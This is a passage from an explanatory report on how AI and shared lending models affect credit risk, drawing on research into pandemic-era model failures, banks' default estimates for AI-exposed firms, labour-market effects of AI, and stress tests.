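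The full model has a similar pattern. When errors overlap, the market splits into three parts. Some lenders screen lightly and charge one low rate. Others screen precisely and charge more to borrowers who are harder to judge. The rest do not screen, charge the highest rate, and lend to both bad borrowers and good ones whom other lenders failed to recognise. When errors are independent, rates rise smoothly instead, and the lenders with the most precise screening charge the most.

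*Lending models that make similar mistakes can reshape borrowing costs* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a finding from the October 2026 paper that overlapping errors can lower the rate charged at each level of screening skill but still raise what the average borrower pays. This happens because more of the lending takes place in the expensive parts of the market.

The theory also shows how one lender's new software can make another lender's risk model perform worse. Suppose the cheap lender in the example buys an AI system that catches all 100 bad applicants and still accepts the same 720 good ones. The careful lender now receives the bad applicants that the cheap one used to accept, and it mistakenly accepts 10 of them. Its default rate rises from zero to 10%, although its model and the original applicants haven't changed. The careful lender would see this as an outside shift and would probably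 look for the cause in the economy.

The model omits some important features of real lending. High interest rates never cause a default in it, so it lacks the pricing feedback described earlier. It also assumes that a better lender's errors are always a subset of a worse lender's. Two banks that use the same vendor but different data might share many errors without fitting that pattern.

In another theoretical paper, *A Dynamic Theory of Lending Standards* (Fishman, Parker and Straub, 2020), tighter screening by some banks worsens the future pool of borrowers for every bank, which gives them all a reason to keep screening tightly. A downturn can therefore outlast its original cause. This can happen without identical models, but they could make banks tighten at the same time.

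### Evidence on shared models

The clearest measured effect of shared lending software comes from the 1990s, when US mortgage lenders adopted automated underwriting systems. These use statistical rules to decide whether to approve a loan. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) finds that the systems let households borrow more, which raised house prices. The systems also spread common credit standards across lenders, and house prices in different places began to move more closely together.

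Owning mortgages from many cities protects an investor less if the same software loosens or tightens credit in all those cities. The software may therefore have contributed to the default correlation that rating agencies struggled to estimate, although Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's finding is about house prices, not ratings.

Evidence on newer AI mostly shows how many firms use it. *U.S. Banks' Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending* (2025) reports that the share of US banks using AI rose from 14% in 2017 to 43% in 2019. Nordqvist cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 75% of 118 financial firms were already using AI, though for many purposes besides lending. High adoption makes crowding possible, but two banks that use AI may have quite different models. Even banks with different suppliers may make the same errors if the suppliers trained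 their models on the same credit files.

Borrowers' use of AI could make lenders' errors more alike too. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* reports that rewriting the descriptions in online loan applications with ChatGPT made them more formal and detailed, removed spelling mistakes, and made readers more willing to lend. Lenders that learn about applicants from their writing may all learn less once chatbots polish every application.

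AI could also reduce these problems. In the 2025 draft, Farboodi and colleagues model AI as a technology that lowers the cost of judging the most opaque borrowers. New lenders then compete for good borrowers who had been paying the highest rates, and lenders that do not screen have to lower their rates to keep lending. This result depends on AI helping most with the most opaque borrowers. If the cost falls instead for fairly transparent borrowers, as it might under data-sharing rules, the borrowers paying the highest rates can end up better or worse off.

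Some evidence suggests that AI widens borrowers' choice of lender. The study of US banks found that banks that made greater use of AI lent significantly more to distant small businesses, about which they had less soft information. If a local bank misjudges a firm, the firm may then be able to apply to a distant bank, but this helps only if that bank's model does not make the same mistake.

Accuracy figures from individual banks do not show whether the banks' errors overlap. In the example above, both lenders reject the same 10% of good applicants when their errors overlap and only 2% when their errors are independent, although each lender's accuracy is the same in both cases. A supervisor could check for overlap by running the same past applicants through several banks' models and counting the good borrowers that all the models reject. The count would have to leave out applicants who never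 received a loan.

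## What the pandemic showed about lending models under sudden change

In 2020 US unemployment rose from about 3% to 13%, a larger jump than any in the data behind lenders' models. A default model that relied on unemployment would likely have predicted a wave of defaults. But *Macroeconomic Parameter Instability in Auto Loan Loss Models* (Fritsch and Prescott, 2026) shows that defaults on car loans fell. The federal government had sent households very large payments, and lenders had granted forbearance, which lets a borrower pause payments.

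Other loan data also lack the expected surge in defaults. In *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026), loans made in 2020 and 2021 defaulted at rates of 0.68% and 1.00%, close to the 0.83–0.89% for loans made in 2015 and 2016. Giving the model economic data improved its ranking of borrowers only a quarter to a third as much as it had in the 2007–2009 crisis. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) finds that in Brazilian credit data from early 2020, a larger share of the change was in who repaid rather than in applicants' traits. It suggests that relief measures by banks and credit bureaus were the reason.

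The pandemic is therefore a natural experiment with two treatments, an economic shock and a rescue, that arrived almost together.

### Car loans approved by software and by people

At many US car lenders, software approves or rejects the clear-cut loan applications and passes the rest to a credit analyst, who decides without seeing everything the software considered. The software seems to do well in normal times. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, cites a randomized experiment in which algorithms produced lower default rates and higher profits than human underwriters. Khoei tested whether software also did well during the pandemic.

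Software tends to approve the safest applicants, so directly comparing the loans it approved with other loans would be misleading. Khoei therefore looked for credit scores at which a lender's use of software jumped. At Nissan's finance company, the share of loans approved by software rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen's, it rose by 20 points at 660 and 24 points at 700. Nissan borrowers with scores of 719 and 721 are almost equally risky, but software is more likely to have approved those with 721. If they default more often, the method of approval is a plausible cause.

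Khoei compared 179,968 loans from 2018 to 2022 whose borrowers had scores within 20 points of a cut-off. Before the pandemic, software and people did about equally well. The table shows how much worse software did relative to people once the pandemic began. Its ranges are calculated from Khoei's test statistics.

| Default within | Average default rate, all years | Increase in software's default rate relative to people's | 95% range |
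|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.3% | 3.6 points | −0.7 to 7.9 |
| 24 months | 1.4% | 9.1 points | 1.4 to 16.8 |
| 36 months | 2.7% | 14.3 points | 2.5 to 26.1 |

The direction of this result is more believable than its size, because the gaps are enormous for loans that so rarely default. The gaps apply only to borrowers for whom crossing the cut-off changed who made the decision, about 6% of those near it after the pandemic began. To estimate the effect on these borrowers, the method essentially multiplies the small difference in default rates across the cut-off by about 18, so the 9.1-point gap rests on a difference of about half a percentage point. Even that difference is surprisingly large, since Khoei's averages imply that only about 0.5% of all pandemic-era loans near the cut-offs defaulted within 24 months.

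The cut-offs also lie between 660 and 720, too high to provide evidence about subprime borrowers. To cover them, Khoei compared lenders that used only software with lenders that used both methods, across about 4.5 million loans. Default rates at the fully automated lenders rose relative to those at the mixed lenders, by 1.2 percentage points within 12 months of the loan, 1.9 points within 24 months and 2.6 points within 36. The 12-month increase was about 2.8 points for borrowers with below-median credit scores and close to zero for the rest. It was also larger for borrowers with low incomes and for those who borrowed a large share of the car's value.

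This second comparison can also mislead, because the two groups of lenders started with different default rates. Before the pandemic, 0.4% of borrowers at the fully automated lenders defaulted within a year, compared with 2.5% at the mixed lenders. Suppose government payments cut the mixed lenders' rate to 1.3% and left the automated lenders' at 0.4%. The calculation would show a relative rise of 1.2 points at the automated lenders, even though their loans had done no worse than before. Khoei adjusts for credit score and income, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

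### What the human underwriters did differently

After the pandemic began, people approved smaller loans than software did, both in amount and relative to the value of the car. Khoei adds that people approved shorter loans, but that difference is not statistically significant. Borrowers' recorded incomes did not change in a way that would explain the gap in defaults.

Khoei concludes that the analysts tightened their standards while the software's stayed the same. Credit scores were less reliable than usual because government payments helped people keep up with their debts and borrowers in forbearance did not count as late. Renton (2020) described this problem in June 2020 in *Lenders Are Having Trouble Figuring Out Who is Creditworthy Today*. An analyst could discount a high score, or ask whether an applicant's employer was about to lay people off. This explanation is reasonable, but the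 loan files record only the analysts' decisions, not their reasons.

Higher interest rates may also explain part of the gap. Rates on software-approved loans rose by about 3.3 percentage points relative to the others, though this estimate is only weakly significant. Khoei thinks lenders were charging for the extra risk of relying on their models, and that the higher rates may have caused some of the defaults. If so, some of the defaults that seem to show the software chose bad borrowers happened because lenders raised rates when they used it.

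The gap narrowed over the three years after the shock, which Khoei attributes to lenders updating their models once they had repayment data from the pandemic. More human review could have helped in the meantime, but analysts were already busy and new ones take time to train. Khoei reports a shift of 2.6 percentage points towards human review, but the paper's averages imply that the share of loans near the cut-offs approved by software rose from 28% before the pandemic to about 41% after it began.

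None of this shows that newer kinds of model cope worse than older ones. *How Do Machine Learning and Non-Traditional Data Affect Credit Scoring?*, by Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues, examines a Chinese online lender in 2017, when a change in regulation caused lending to shrink and credit conditions to worsen. Machine learning with non-traditional data predicted losses better than traditional scoring did. But a contraction in credit is a milder test than a pandemic, since it resembles things that lenders have seen before. A 2020 paper by Hua Kiefer of the FDIC and Tom Mayock, summarized in regreport.info's *Paper implies ‘significant source of risk’ for lenders* (2020), also warns that instability is a danger for lenders that rely heavily on either statistical models or machine learning.

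### Online lenders in March 2020

Software can also leave a lender with no basis for lending. Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2021), in *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?*, studied a website that sends small firms' loan applications to dozens of online lenders. These lenders feed credit scores and bank statements into statistical models and have no long relationship with the borrower.

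In March 2020 the site received 7,470 completed applications, compared with 3,157 a year earlier. Applicants looked safer as the crisis deepened. Between the first and second halves of the month, owners' average credit score rose from 657 to 680 and firms' average bank balance rose from about $21,000 to $30,000. But the bank figures covered the previous three months, mostly before the lockdowns. A model fitted before the pandemic would have rated these firms as better risks while many of them were losing customers.

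Nevertheless, an applicant's chance of getting at least one offer fell from 48% at the start of March to 14% at the end. The terms of the remaining offers hardly changed. Interest rates rose only in the last week, by about four percentage points, on loans that typically cost more than 80% a year. Loan sizes and repayment periods showed no consistent change, and firms in places under lockdown received much the same terms as firms elsewhere. Restaurants' chance of an offer fell by an extra 18 percentage points, so lenders took some account of which firms were in trouble, but this explains little of the overall drop in offers.

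### Distrust of models or lack of money

Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz have given two explanations for the collapse. In a 2022 revision of their paper, they argued that the lenders had run out of money. In the published version, *Models behaving badly* (2025), they argue instead that the lenders kept using their old models until they realized the models no longer worked, and then stopped.

Lack of money is a possible explanation because these lenders take no deposits. They borrow against the loans they have made or sell them to investors, and both sources of money can disappear when borrowers fall behind. At OnDeck, one of the larger online lenders, the share of loans not being repaid on schedule rose from 7.6% at the end of 2019 to 22% at the end of March 2020. Prices also collapsed for bonds backed by the loans of another lender, Kabbage. One class sold for about 6% of face value in early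 April before recovering to 90% in July.

The pattern of withdrawals also fits this explanation. A typical lender approved applicants at its usual rate and then abruptly stopped. The chance of an offer fell about equally for strong and weak applicants, whereas lenders that had only become more cautious would be expected to turn away the weakest first. The lenders with the riskiest customers tended to withdraw first.

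The most careful test compared different lenders' responses to the same applicant, which was possible because the site sent each application to an average of 5.5 lenders. Before the crisis, lenders that specialized in risky borrowers were more likely than cautious lenders to make an offer. After 12 March that difference disappeared. Since the applicant is the same in each comparison, the change must have come from the lenders. The 2022 paper interprets this as a sign that the lenders specializing in risky borrowers had lost their funding.

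A lender that stops trusting its model might also stop lending abruptly, and the 2022 paper concedes that the two kinds of lender would behave identically. It argues that distrust of models cannot easily explain why the cautious lenders kept lending for longer. But lenders to risky firms may have had more reason to distrust their models, because their customers had smaller reserves. The unchanged loan terms favor distrust of models as the explanation, since a lender that could still measure risk would probably have charged the most exposed firms more before it stopped lending to everyone.

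Ben-David and colleagues also point out that banks, which know many of their borrowers personally, kept lending. But banks also differ in having deposits, so the comparison cannot settle why the other lenders withdrew. The published paper's abstract is suitably cautious, describing the withdrawal as "likely due to" the risk that those lenders' models were wrong.

The two causes may be hard to separate even in principle. Investors who buy online loans rely on the lender's model to value them. If investors stop trusting the model, their distrust causes the lender to run out of money, even if the lender still trusts it. Whichever cause was at work, many lenders withdrew within about two weeks, which left applicants with few alternatives, as in the crowding examples above.

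### A model that predicted too many defaults

Lenders and regulators use a different kind of model to predict total losses in a recession. It combines borrowers' traits with economic data such as unemployment. Fritsch and Prescott, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, built one from a sample of US credit files covering 296,388 car loans between 2000 and 2025.

Every six months, each loan is up to date, 30 to 89 days late, in default, or closed without default. The model estimates the chance of moving from one state to another. For a loan that is up to date, the equation for default is:

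ln(chance of default / chance of staying up to date) = T + γ × U + δ × H

T is a weighted sum of the borrower's and the loan's traits, U is the past year's change in the state's unemployment rate in percentage points, and H is the past year's change in house prices. Each extra percentage point in U multiplies the ratio on the left by e^γ.

Fritsch and Prescott first fitted the model to data from 2000 to 2006, then refitted it every six months on all the data since 2000. In the 2006 fit, each extra percentage point of unemployment raised the ratio by about 16%. After the 2007–2009 recession the figure was slightly under 10%, and after 2020 it was about 3%. Because these effects compound, a severe recession that raised unemployment by ten points would multiply the ratio by 4.4 at 16% a point, but only by 1.3 at 3%.

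The December 2019 version of the model, given the unemployment and house prices that followed, overstated defaults over 2020 and 2021 by about one percentage point, or 25%, predicting a default rate of roughly 5% when the actual rate was 4%. The error was largest for subprime borrowers in percentage points, but largest for the safest borrowers relative to actual defaults. Refitting the model in June 2020 removed about two thirds of the overall error, and the new unemployment effect accounted for around half of that improvement.

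A simpler model that predicts only whether a loan defaults did worse, overstating defaults by 34%. It ignores the many borrowers who pay off their loans early or catch up after missing a payment. Lenders and regulators often use models like this, so their forecasts may have been further off than Fritsch and Prescott's.

A borrower who has paused payments under forbearance cannot fall behind, so Fritsch and Prescott tested forbearance's influence by removing every loan that had ever entered it. The model's predictions barely changed. They also added a variable for 2020 and 2021 to account for anything peculiar to those years. The unemployment effect still fell, though more slowly, and settled slightly higher. Changes in the mix of borrowers contributed only slightly.

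These checks do not rule out government support as the cause. Borrowers who never asked for forbearance still received stimulus payments, and people who lost their jobs received unusually generous benefits. The estimate stayed low in later refits, but each refit uses all the data since 2000, so every version after 2020 still includes the months when unemployment soared and defaults fell. An estimate of 3% in 2025 therefore does not show that borrowers who lose their jobs that year are at little risk. A model fitted only to later years would be a better guide, but those years contain no recession.

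The earlier fall, from 16% to under 10%, is harder to attribute to rescue payments, because support for households in 2007–2009 was far smaller. That fall suggests that the link between unemployment and default was unreliable well before the pandemic. Fritsch and Prescott see a connection to the Lucas critique.

### How both errors could happen at once

Khoei found that loans approved by software did worse than loans approved by people, while Fritsch and Prescott found that a model predicted more defaults than occurred. These findings can both be true because Khoei compared two groups of loans, and Fritsch and Prescott compared all loans with a forecast.

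Suppose, as an invented example, that software and analysts each approve 1,000 loans, and that 30 in each group would normally default. Unemployment rises sharply, and a forecasting model predicts 60 defaults in each group. Government payments help most borrowers keep repaying, so only 25 of the software's loans and 15 of the analysts' loans default. The model predicted three times as many defaults as occurred, but the software's loans still defaulted two thirds more often than the analysts'.

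Government support could make lending models underestimate or overestimate risk. It kept people's payment records clean, so software that relied on credit scores underestimated risk. It also replaced much of the income that people lost, so a model that relied on unemployment overestimated risk. A lender that used both kinds of model could have been too generous to individual applicants and too pessimistic about its loan book in the same month.

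### How far the pandemic resembles automation

The pandemic is weak evidence about what happens when people lose their jobs to AI, because the recession was short and the government replaced so much of the income people lost. A household can get through a few months on benefits and savings. But a translator or an accountant whose skills have lost their value may need to retrain or accept lower pay, and no government has committed to paying her in the meantime.

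AI may also put different borrowers at risk than the pandemic did. Khoei compared lenders and found the damage among people with low scores and low incomes, whereas Hurlin and Pérignon find that AI-related income risk is greatest among people whom scoring models rate as safest. Automated lenders tend to approve these borrowers without human review. Even when an analyst reviews the file, AI layoffs may be harder to foresee than those of March 2020, when restaurants were visibly closing.

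Gradual automation would at least give lenders time to retrain their models, which online lenders did not have time to do in March 2020. Khoei's gap narrowed, which suggests that retraining can work, but the narrowing took years.

But retraining on data that includes the pandemic creates a new risk. A model fitted to Fritsch and Prescott's full data gives unemployment almost no weight. If AI raised unemployment by five percentage points, the model would predict a rise of about 16% in the ratio of defaults to loans staying up to date. With the 2006 estimate, the predicted ratio would slightly more than double. If the next shock comes without stimulus payments, the newer model would predict too few defaults rather than too many. Canals-Cerda (2026), in *Model Risk Under CECL*, recommends building models that lenders can adapt quickly to new shocks, and lenders can also adjust a model's output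 by hand. Both approaches require a judgment about how much to treat 2020 as a guide to the next recession.

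## What data on banks, borrowers and workers show about AI so far

Nobody appears to have shown that AI has made any lender's default model fail. Showing this would require the model's past predictions, the defaults that followed, and a way to separate the effect of AI from the effects of interest rates, house prices and other factors. There is better evidence on some of the steps that could lead to a failure, beginning with banks' own estimates of risk.

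### European banks after ChatGPT

Euro-area banks became more optimistic about firms in the industries that AI could change most. In the European Central Bank working paper *Headwind or tailwind?*, Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues (2026) used a register in which each bank reports its own PD for every firm that owes it more than €25,000. They studied unlisted, non-financial firms in Germany, France, Italy and Spain from 2021 through 2024. The sample has about 6.8 million observations, each covering one firm at one bank in one quarter.

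They sorted industries by AI exposure, an index of how far AI can do the tasks of an occupation or industry. Exposure does not measure adoption or job loss. They also measured public attention to AI in each country, using Google searches and Wikipedia page views. Attention was flat until the third quarter of 2022 and rose sharply after ChatGPT's release.

When attention rose by one standard deviation, banks' PDs for firms in the most exposed quarter of industries fell by about 5% relative to their PDs for other firms. A fall of that size would lower a PD of 2% to 1.9%. The direction was the same with five different exposure indices. The relative fall also appeared among firms that stayed with the same bank, so it does not come from firms moving to more lenient lenders.

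The cut was about 7% for firms that relied on labour less than average, but about 3% for firms that relied on it more. Buchetti and colleagues suggest that AI mainly lowers costs for firms where labour is just one input, but also threatens the business of firms where labour is central to what they sell.

Banks that lent to the same firm in the same quarter often gave it different probabilities of default (PDs). Banks with at least 10% of their corporate lending in the firm's industry cut their PDs by a further 11–16%. Banks that had only known the firm for a long time did not differ from the others. The specialists may have understood the technology better, or been too optimistic about an industry they already lent heavily to. Later repayments are not yet enough to tell which explanation is right.

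Buchetti and colleagues warn that these findings describe what banks believe and do not prove that AI has made exposed firms safer. Too little time has passed since ChatGPT's release to check the average 5% cut against defaults. The researchers also measured exposure by industry, so a firm in a highly exposed industry may never have used AI. But the beliefs already matter, because a bank that uses its own PDs to calculate capital requirements can hold less capital when those PDs fall. If the optimism is wrong, banks will have too little capital against loans to the industries that AI changes most.

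### Market leaders lost part of their advantage

Leading firms have usually been safer borrowers than their smallest competitors. Buchetti and colleagues ranked firms by their sales in the three years before ChatGPT, within narrow industries in each country. They compared firms in the same market that borrowed from the same bank in the same quarter. In highly exposed markets, a rise of one standard deviation in attention raised the leader's PD by about 8% relative to the smallest firm's. For example, a leader's PD that had been 50% of the smallest firm's would rise to 54% of it. Leaders' PDs did not rise in absolute terms, because leaders shared in the general optimism about their industries.

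Relative to the smallest firm, a leader in a highly exposed market also had about 3.8% less outstanding credit for each standard-deviation increase in attention. The chance that one of its banking relationships ended in a given quarter rose by 1.2 percentage points, from a base of 7.1%. Some leaders may have wanted to borrow less, and the study does not separate their decisions from the banks'.

The repayment data come closest to showing that AI has changed a relationship risk models rely on. Buchetti and colleagues looked at which firms fell into arrears over the following year; about 8.2% did. In highly exposed markets, the leading firms' advantage in avoiding arrears shrank by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points for each standard deviation of attention. This held even among firms that banks had given the same average PD. Banks had reduced the advantage they credited to leading firms, but apparently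 not by enough.

This does not establish that the banks' models failed. The change is small, and the study counts arrears that may never become defaults, whereas a PD is meant to predict only default. The timing does not establish the cause either. Buchetti and colleagues cannot tell whether banks foresaw the leaders' troubles or reacted to early signs of them. Euro-area interest rates also began to rise in 2022, which could have affected large and small firms differently in exposed industries.

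### Bond investors and US banks

US bond investors seem to have been less optimistic than European banks. *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* compares US companies' credit spreads, the extra interest they pay above a safe rate, before and after ChatGPT's release. It reports that spreads became nearly 0.08 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of AI exposure in a company's workforce. On the $1.74 trillion of bonds that highly exposed firms had outstanding, that would cost about $1.39 billion a year.

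The two results can both be true. A spread also compensates investors for uncertainty, so it can rise even if they don't expect more defaults on average. And the US study measured how exposed a company's own workers were, while the European banks were most optimistic about exposed firms that relied little on labour.

Banks' estimates of default risk have moved much further for a few types of company. *AI Winners & Losers*, by the credit data seller Credit Benchmark, averages the probabilities of default that banks assign to large borrowers. Between May 2023 and May 2026, the average rose by 92%, to 1.38%, for companies that run call centres and back offices for other businesses. It rose by 56% for recruitment firms and 43% for IT consultancies, but fell by 15% for cloud computing companies.

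The outsourcing figure is based on only twelve companies, and small samples have been misleading in this exercise before. The rise for education companies was 131% in a sample of eight, but 58% after Credit Benchmark added four more. Credit Benchmark's labels also make the pattern look neater than it is, because it classes publishing and advertising as "mixed" on the grounds that they improved. Both were widely expected to suffer from AI, but their average probabilities of default fell by 12% and 30% respectively.

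In the Federal Reserve's January 2026 survey of loan officers, most banks said they were less likely to lend to businesses that AI was harming, according to GlobeSt's *AI Exposure Emerges as Factor in Bank Lending Decisions* (2026). This reluctance to lend could produce deployment feedback if, for example, a call-centre company defaults because no bank will refinance its debt.

### Layoffs blamed on AI and measured effects

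Borrowers' jobs matter more to a mortgage or credit-card lender than companies' default probabilities do. The chief executives of Block and Bolt, two payments companies, have said that AI was a driving force behind their layoffs. But in *Are fears of AI taking jobs overblown?* (Pizzolato, 2026), the finance professor Tania Babina says there is no systematic evidence that AI is taking jobs. Layoff announcements are poor evidence either way, because a company that hired too many people may credit AI for the cuts to look better, and a company that quietly stops hiring doesn't make an announcement.

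Payroll records are more informative. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month, and found no widespread job losses. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and they did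 not adjust base pay.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. More and less exposed occupations had already diverged around the time of the pandemic, although by November 2022 the more exposed ones had returned to roughly their earlier relative position. The gap shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. But it remains when they exclude technology companies and computer jobs, and it has grown since July 2025, when it was 15% and US interest rates were long past their peak. AI is a plausible cause of at least part of the gap.

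Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that US unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among young workers. Workers in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing their jobs any faster.

A long job search uses up savings, so it should make someone who loses a job more likely to default. As with the invented lender, PDs can then rise even if layoffs do not, and a lender that tracked only layoffs would miss the change.

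Slow hiring may also explain why layoff data show no surge. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, which Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues launched in 2026, counts new claims for unemployment benefits by the AI exposure of the claimant's previous occupation. Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge in claims from exposed workers up to May 2026. The September update showed the three-month average of these claims falling by about 4% or 9%, depending on the exposure index. But people who have never had a job generally cannot claim, so the tracker would miss most graduates who fail to find a first job.

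Claims did rise among college-educated workers in exposed occupations, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. These are small parts of the state's workforce, but a bank that specialises in lending to Bay Area professionals could have many of these workers as customers.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national survey to examine whether AI had harmed recent US graduates, as many people expected. In June, July and August 2026, these graduates' unemployment had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people with no degree. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but the increase in 2026 was still not significant.

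This is evidence against a collapse in graduate employment, but it does not rule out the payroll result. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop still counts as employed. If that is common, unemployment would stay low while young people earned less than people with their education used to. That would matter to a lender that treats a degree as a sign of future income.

AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). So far the people most affected are mostly too young to have mortgages. A mortgage lender could therefore have a sound loan book today and still face trouble later if older borrowers also struggle to find work.

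### Arrears

No one appears to publish loan arrears by borrowers' AI exposure, so it is not yet clear whether exposed workers have begun to miss more payments. Anderson and Kogler, writing for a mortgage analytics company, note that mortgage data on borrowers' occupations are incomplete, so they used each county's exposure instead. But across states, exposure closely follows the share of adults with a degree, so comparing places cannot easily separate the effects of AI from those of education and the factors that accompany it.

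The available figures do not look like the result of AI layoffs among office workers. In the poorest US postal areas, the share of mortgages at least 90 days late rose from 0.5% in 2021 to 3.0% at the end of 2025, according to MNI's *Lower Income US Borrowers See Rise In Delinquencies*. New York Fed researchers quoted in Axios' *Mortgage delinquencies are rising in low-income neighborhoods* (2026) said borrowers in richer areas "appear largely insulated". Office workers tend to live in richer areas, so AI layoffs should have raised arrears there first.

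In late 2025, 4.8% of US household debt was in arrears, the highest share since 2017. Bloomberg's *US Consumer Delinquencies Jump to Highest in Almost a Decade* (2026) attributes the rise to low-income and young borrowers. Missed payments on federal student loans also returned to US credit files in 2025 after a long pause, which would raise young people's recorded arrears even if AI had no effect, so the rise among young borrowers may not be connected to the payroll data.

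One set of figures seems to show the opposite. VantageScore (2026), a credit-scoring company, reports that the share of borrowers 30 to 59 days late rose by 26.2% in the year to January 2026 among those with the best scores, and by 10.6% among those with the worst. These increases are relative to each group's starting rate, which is very low for the best-rated borrowers. If their rate had been 0.1%, it would have risen to about 0.13%, while a rate of 10% among the worst-rated would have risen to about 11.1%.

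The pattern is still relevant to lenders because the best-rated borrowers are also those Hurlin and Pérignon identify as most exposed to AI. But VantageScore does not divide borrowers by occupation. Early mortgage arrears also rose fastest, by 30.9%, so housing costs are at least as good an explanation as AI.

### A predictor that stopped working

The clearest measured case of AI destroying a predictor's value comes from hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The sample covers 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, split at the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The website added its own tool for writing proposals in April 2023.

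The researchers used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, on a scale from 0 to 18. The score gave most weight to signs that the applicant had read the job post and understood the task, and discounted proposals copied from the applicant's earlier ones. The researchers also had data on how long applicants spent on each proposal, which employers could not see. Before ChatGPT, applicants spent about a minute and a half on a proposal on average, and those who spent longer scored higher.

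The table compares the period before ChatGPT with March to July 2024.

| | Before ChatGPT | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a one-standard-deviation higher score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star completion for each extra point | 1.7 points | 0.0 points |

The last row matters most for risk models. Among the 8,185 hired applicants with full data in the earlier period, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about a five-percentage-point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. In 2024 the score no longer predicted this outcome. The later sample has only 1,659 hires, but its margin of error is about half a percentage point in either direction, small enough to detect an effect as large as the earlier one.

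The score failed because it no longer measured effort. Applicants who took more time were still more likely to do the job well, but anyone could now get a well-tailored proposal in seconds. Proposals written with the website's tool scored 11.88 on average, and those that took longer scored lower. Scores were more spread out than before, so a check that a predictor still varies between applicants would have missed the problem.

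Other things changed on the website too. The average job attracted 63 applications in the later period, up from 29, and more of the applicants were newcomers. But Galdin and Silbert also followed individual workers over time and found that their scores jumped when the website introduced its AI tool, so AI is the most likely cause. A harder problem is that the researchers know how well a job went only for the people who were hired, much as a lender knows only whether the applicants it approved repaid.

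They also simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. In that market, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures depend on a model of how employers and workers behave and are not measurements of what happened on the website.

Within months of ChatGPT's release, employers began to give less weight to good proposals. They could learn quickly because most of the jobs they were hiring for take hours or days. A lender waits a year or more to find out whether a borrower repays. A scoring model fitted in 2022 would have kept giving higher scores to well-written applications until someone retrained it.

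The website's reputation score, which draws mostly on a freelancer's past work, lost much less of its predictive power. Its estimated effect on five-star completions fell by about a fifth, a change within the margin of error. AI made good proposals easy to write, but freelancers still had to finish jobs to build a record. Credit scores rest mainly on repayment records, so they should also be hard to fake with AI, although a good record can still mislead a lender if the borrower's occupation is disappearing. Lenders that rely on what applicants write face much the same problem as employers on Freelancer.

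## Stress scenarios for AI and credit

No lender has loan records from a period when AI put large numbers of borrowers out of work. Estimating what such a period would cost lenders therefore requires a stress test, which assumes a level of job losses and calculates the resulting loan losses.

In May 2026 the Reserve Bank of New Zealand warned that layoffs caused by AI could make it harder for some people to keep up with their home loans, according to interest.co.nz's *Reserve Bank says AI could potentially hit borrowers' ability to repay loans*. A bank needs numbers to set aside capital against that risk. Suppose 6% of borrowers lose their jobs, a fifth of those default, and the bank loses 20% of each defaulted loan. The bank then loses 0.24% of its loan book. If only 3% lose their jobs, the loss is half that, and the calculation can't show which job-loss figure is more likely.

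The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) states several times that its scenarios are not forecasts. Investors do not always distinguish between the two. Bloomberg's *UBS Now Sees Private Credit Defaults Reaching 15% in Worst Case* (2026) reports that US share prices fell in February 2026 after Citrini Research published a scenario in which AI pushed unemployment above 10% by 2028.

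### A stress test for the safest borrowers

Hurlin and Pérignon designed a stress test based on each borrower's exposure to AI, which depends on their occupation. As employers adopt AI, an exposed borrower may lose their job (displacement) or keep it at lower pay (wage compression). Either makes their mortgage harder to repay, which raises their probability of default (PD) and the capital the bank must hold.

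Wage compression is easy to overlook because it does not show up in unemployment figures. A translator who earns €4,000 a month and pays €1,200 on her mortgage spends 30% of her income on it. If competition from AI cuts her income by a quarter, that share rises to 40%, although she still has a job.

Hurlin and Pérignon applied the test to a portfolio of invented borrowers that matches the French residential mortgage market. As the assumed level of AI adoption increased, capital requirements rose six times as much for the safest class of borrowers as for the riskiest. Hurlin and Pérignon call this the safe-tail paradox. It is awkward for banks because the rules require the least capital for the safest class.

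The result assumes that AI exposure is correlated with high income and stable employment, which is well supported, at least in the United States. Workers in highly exposed jobs earn $33 an hour, compared with $20 in the least exposed jobs, according to Pew figures quoted in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026).

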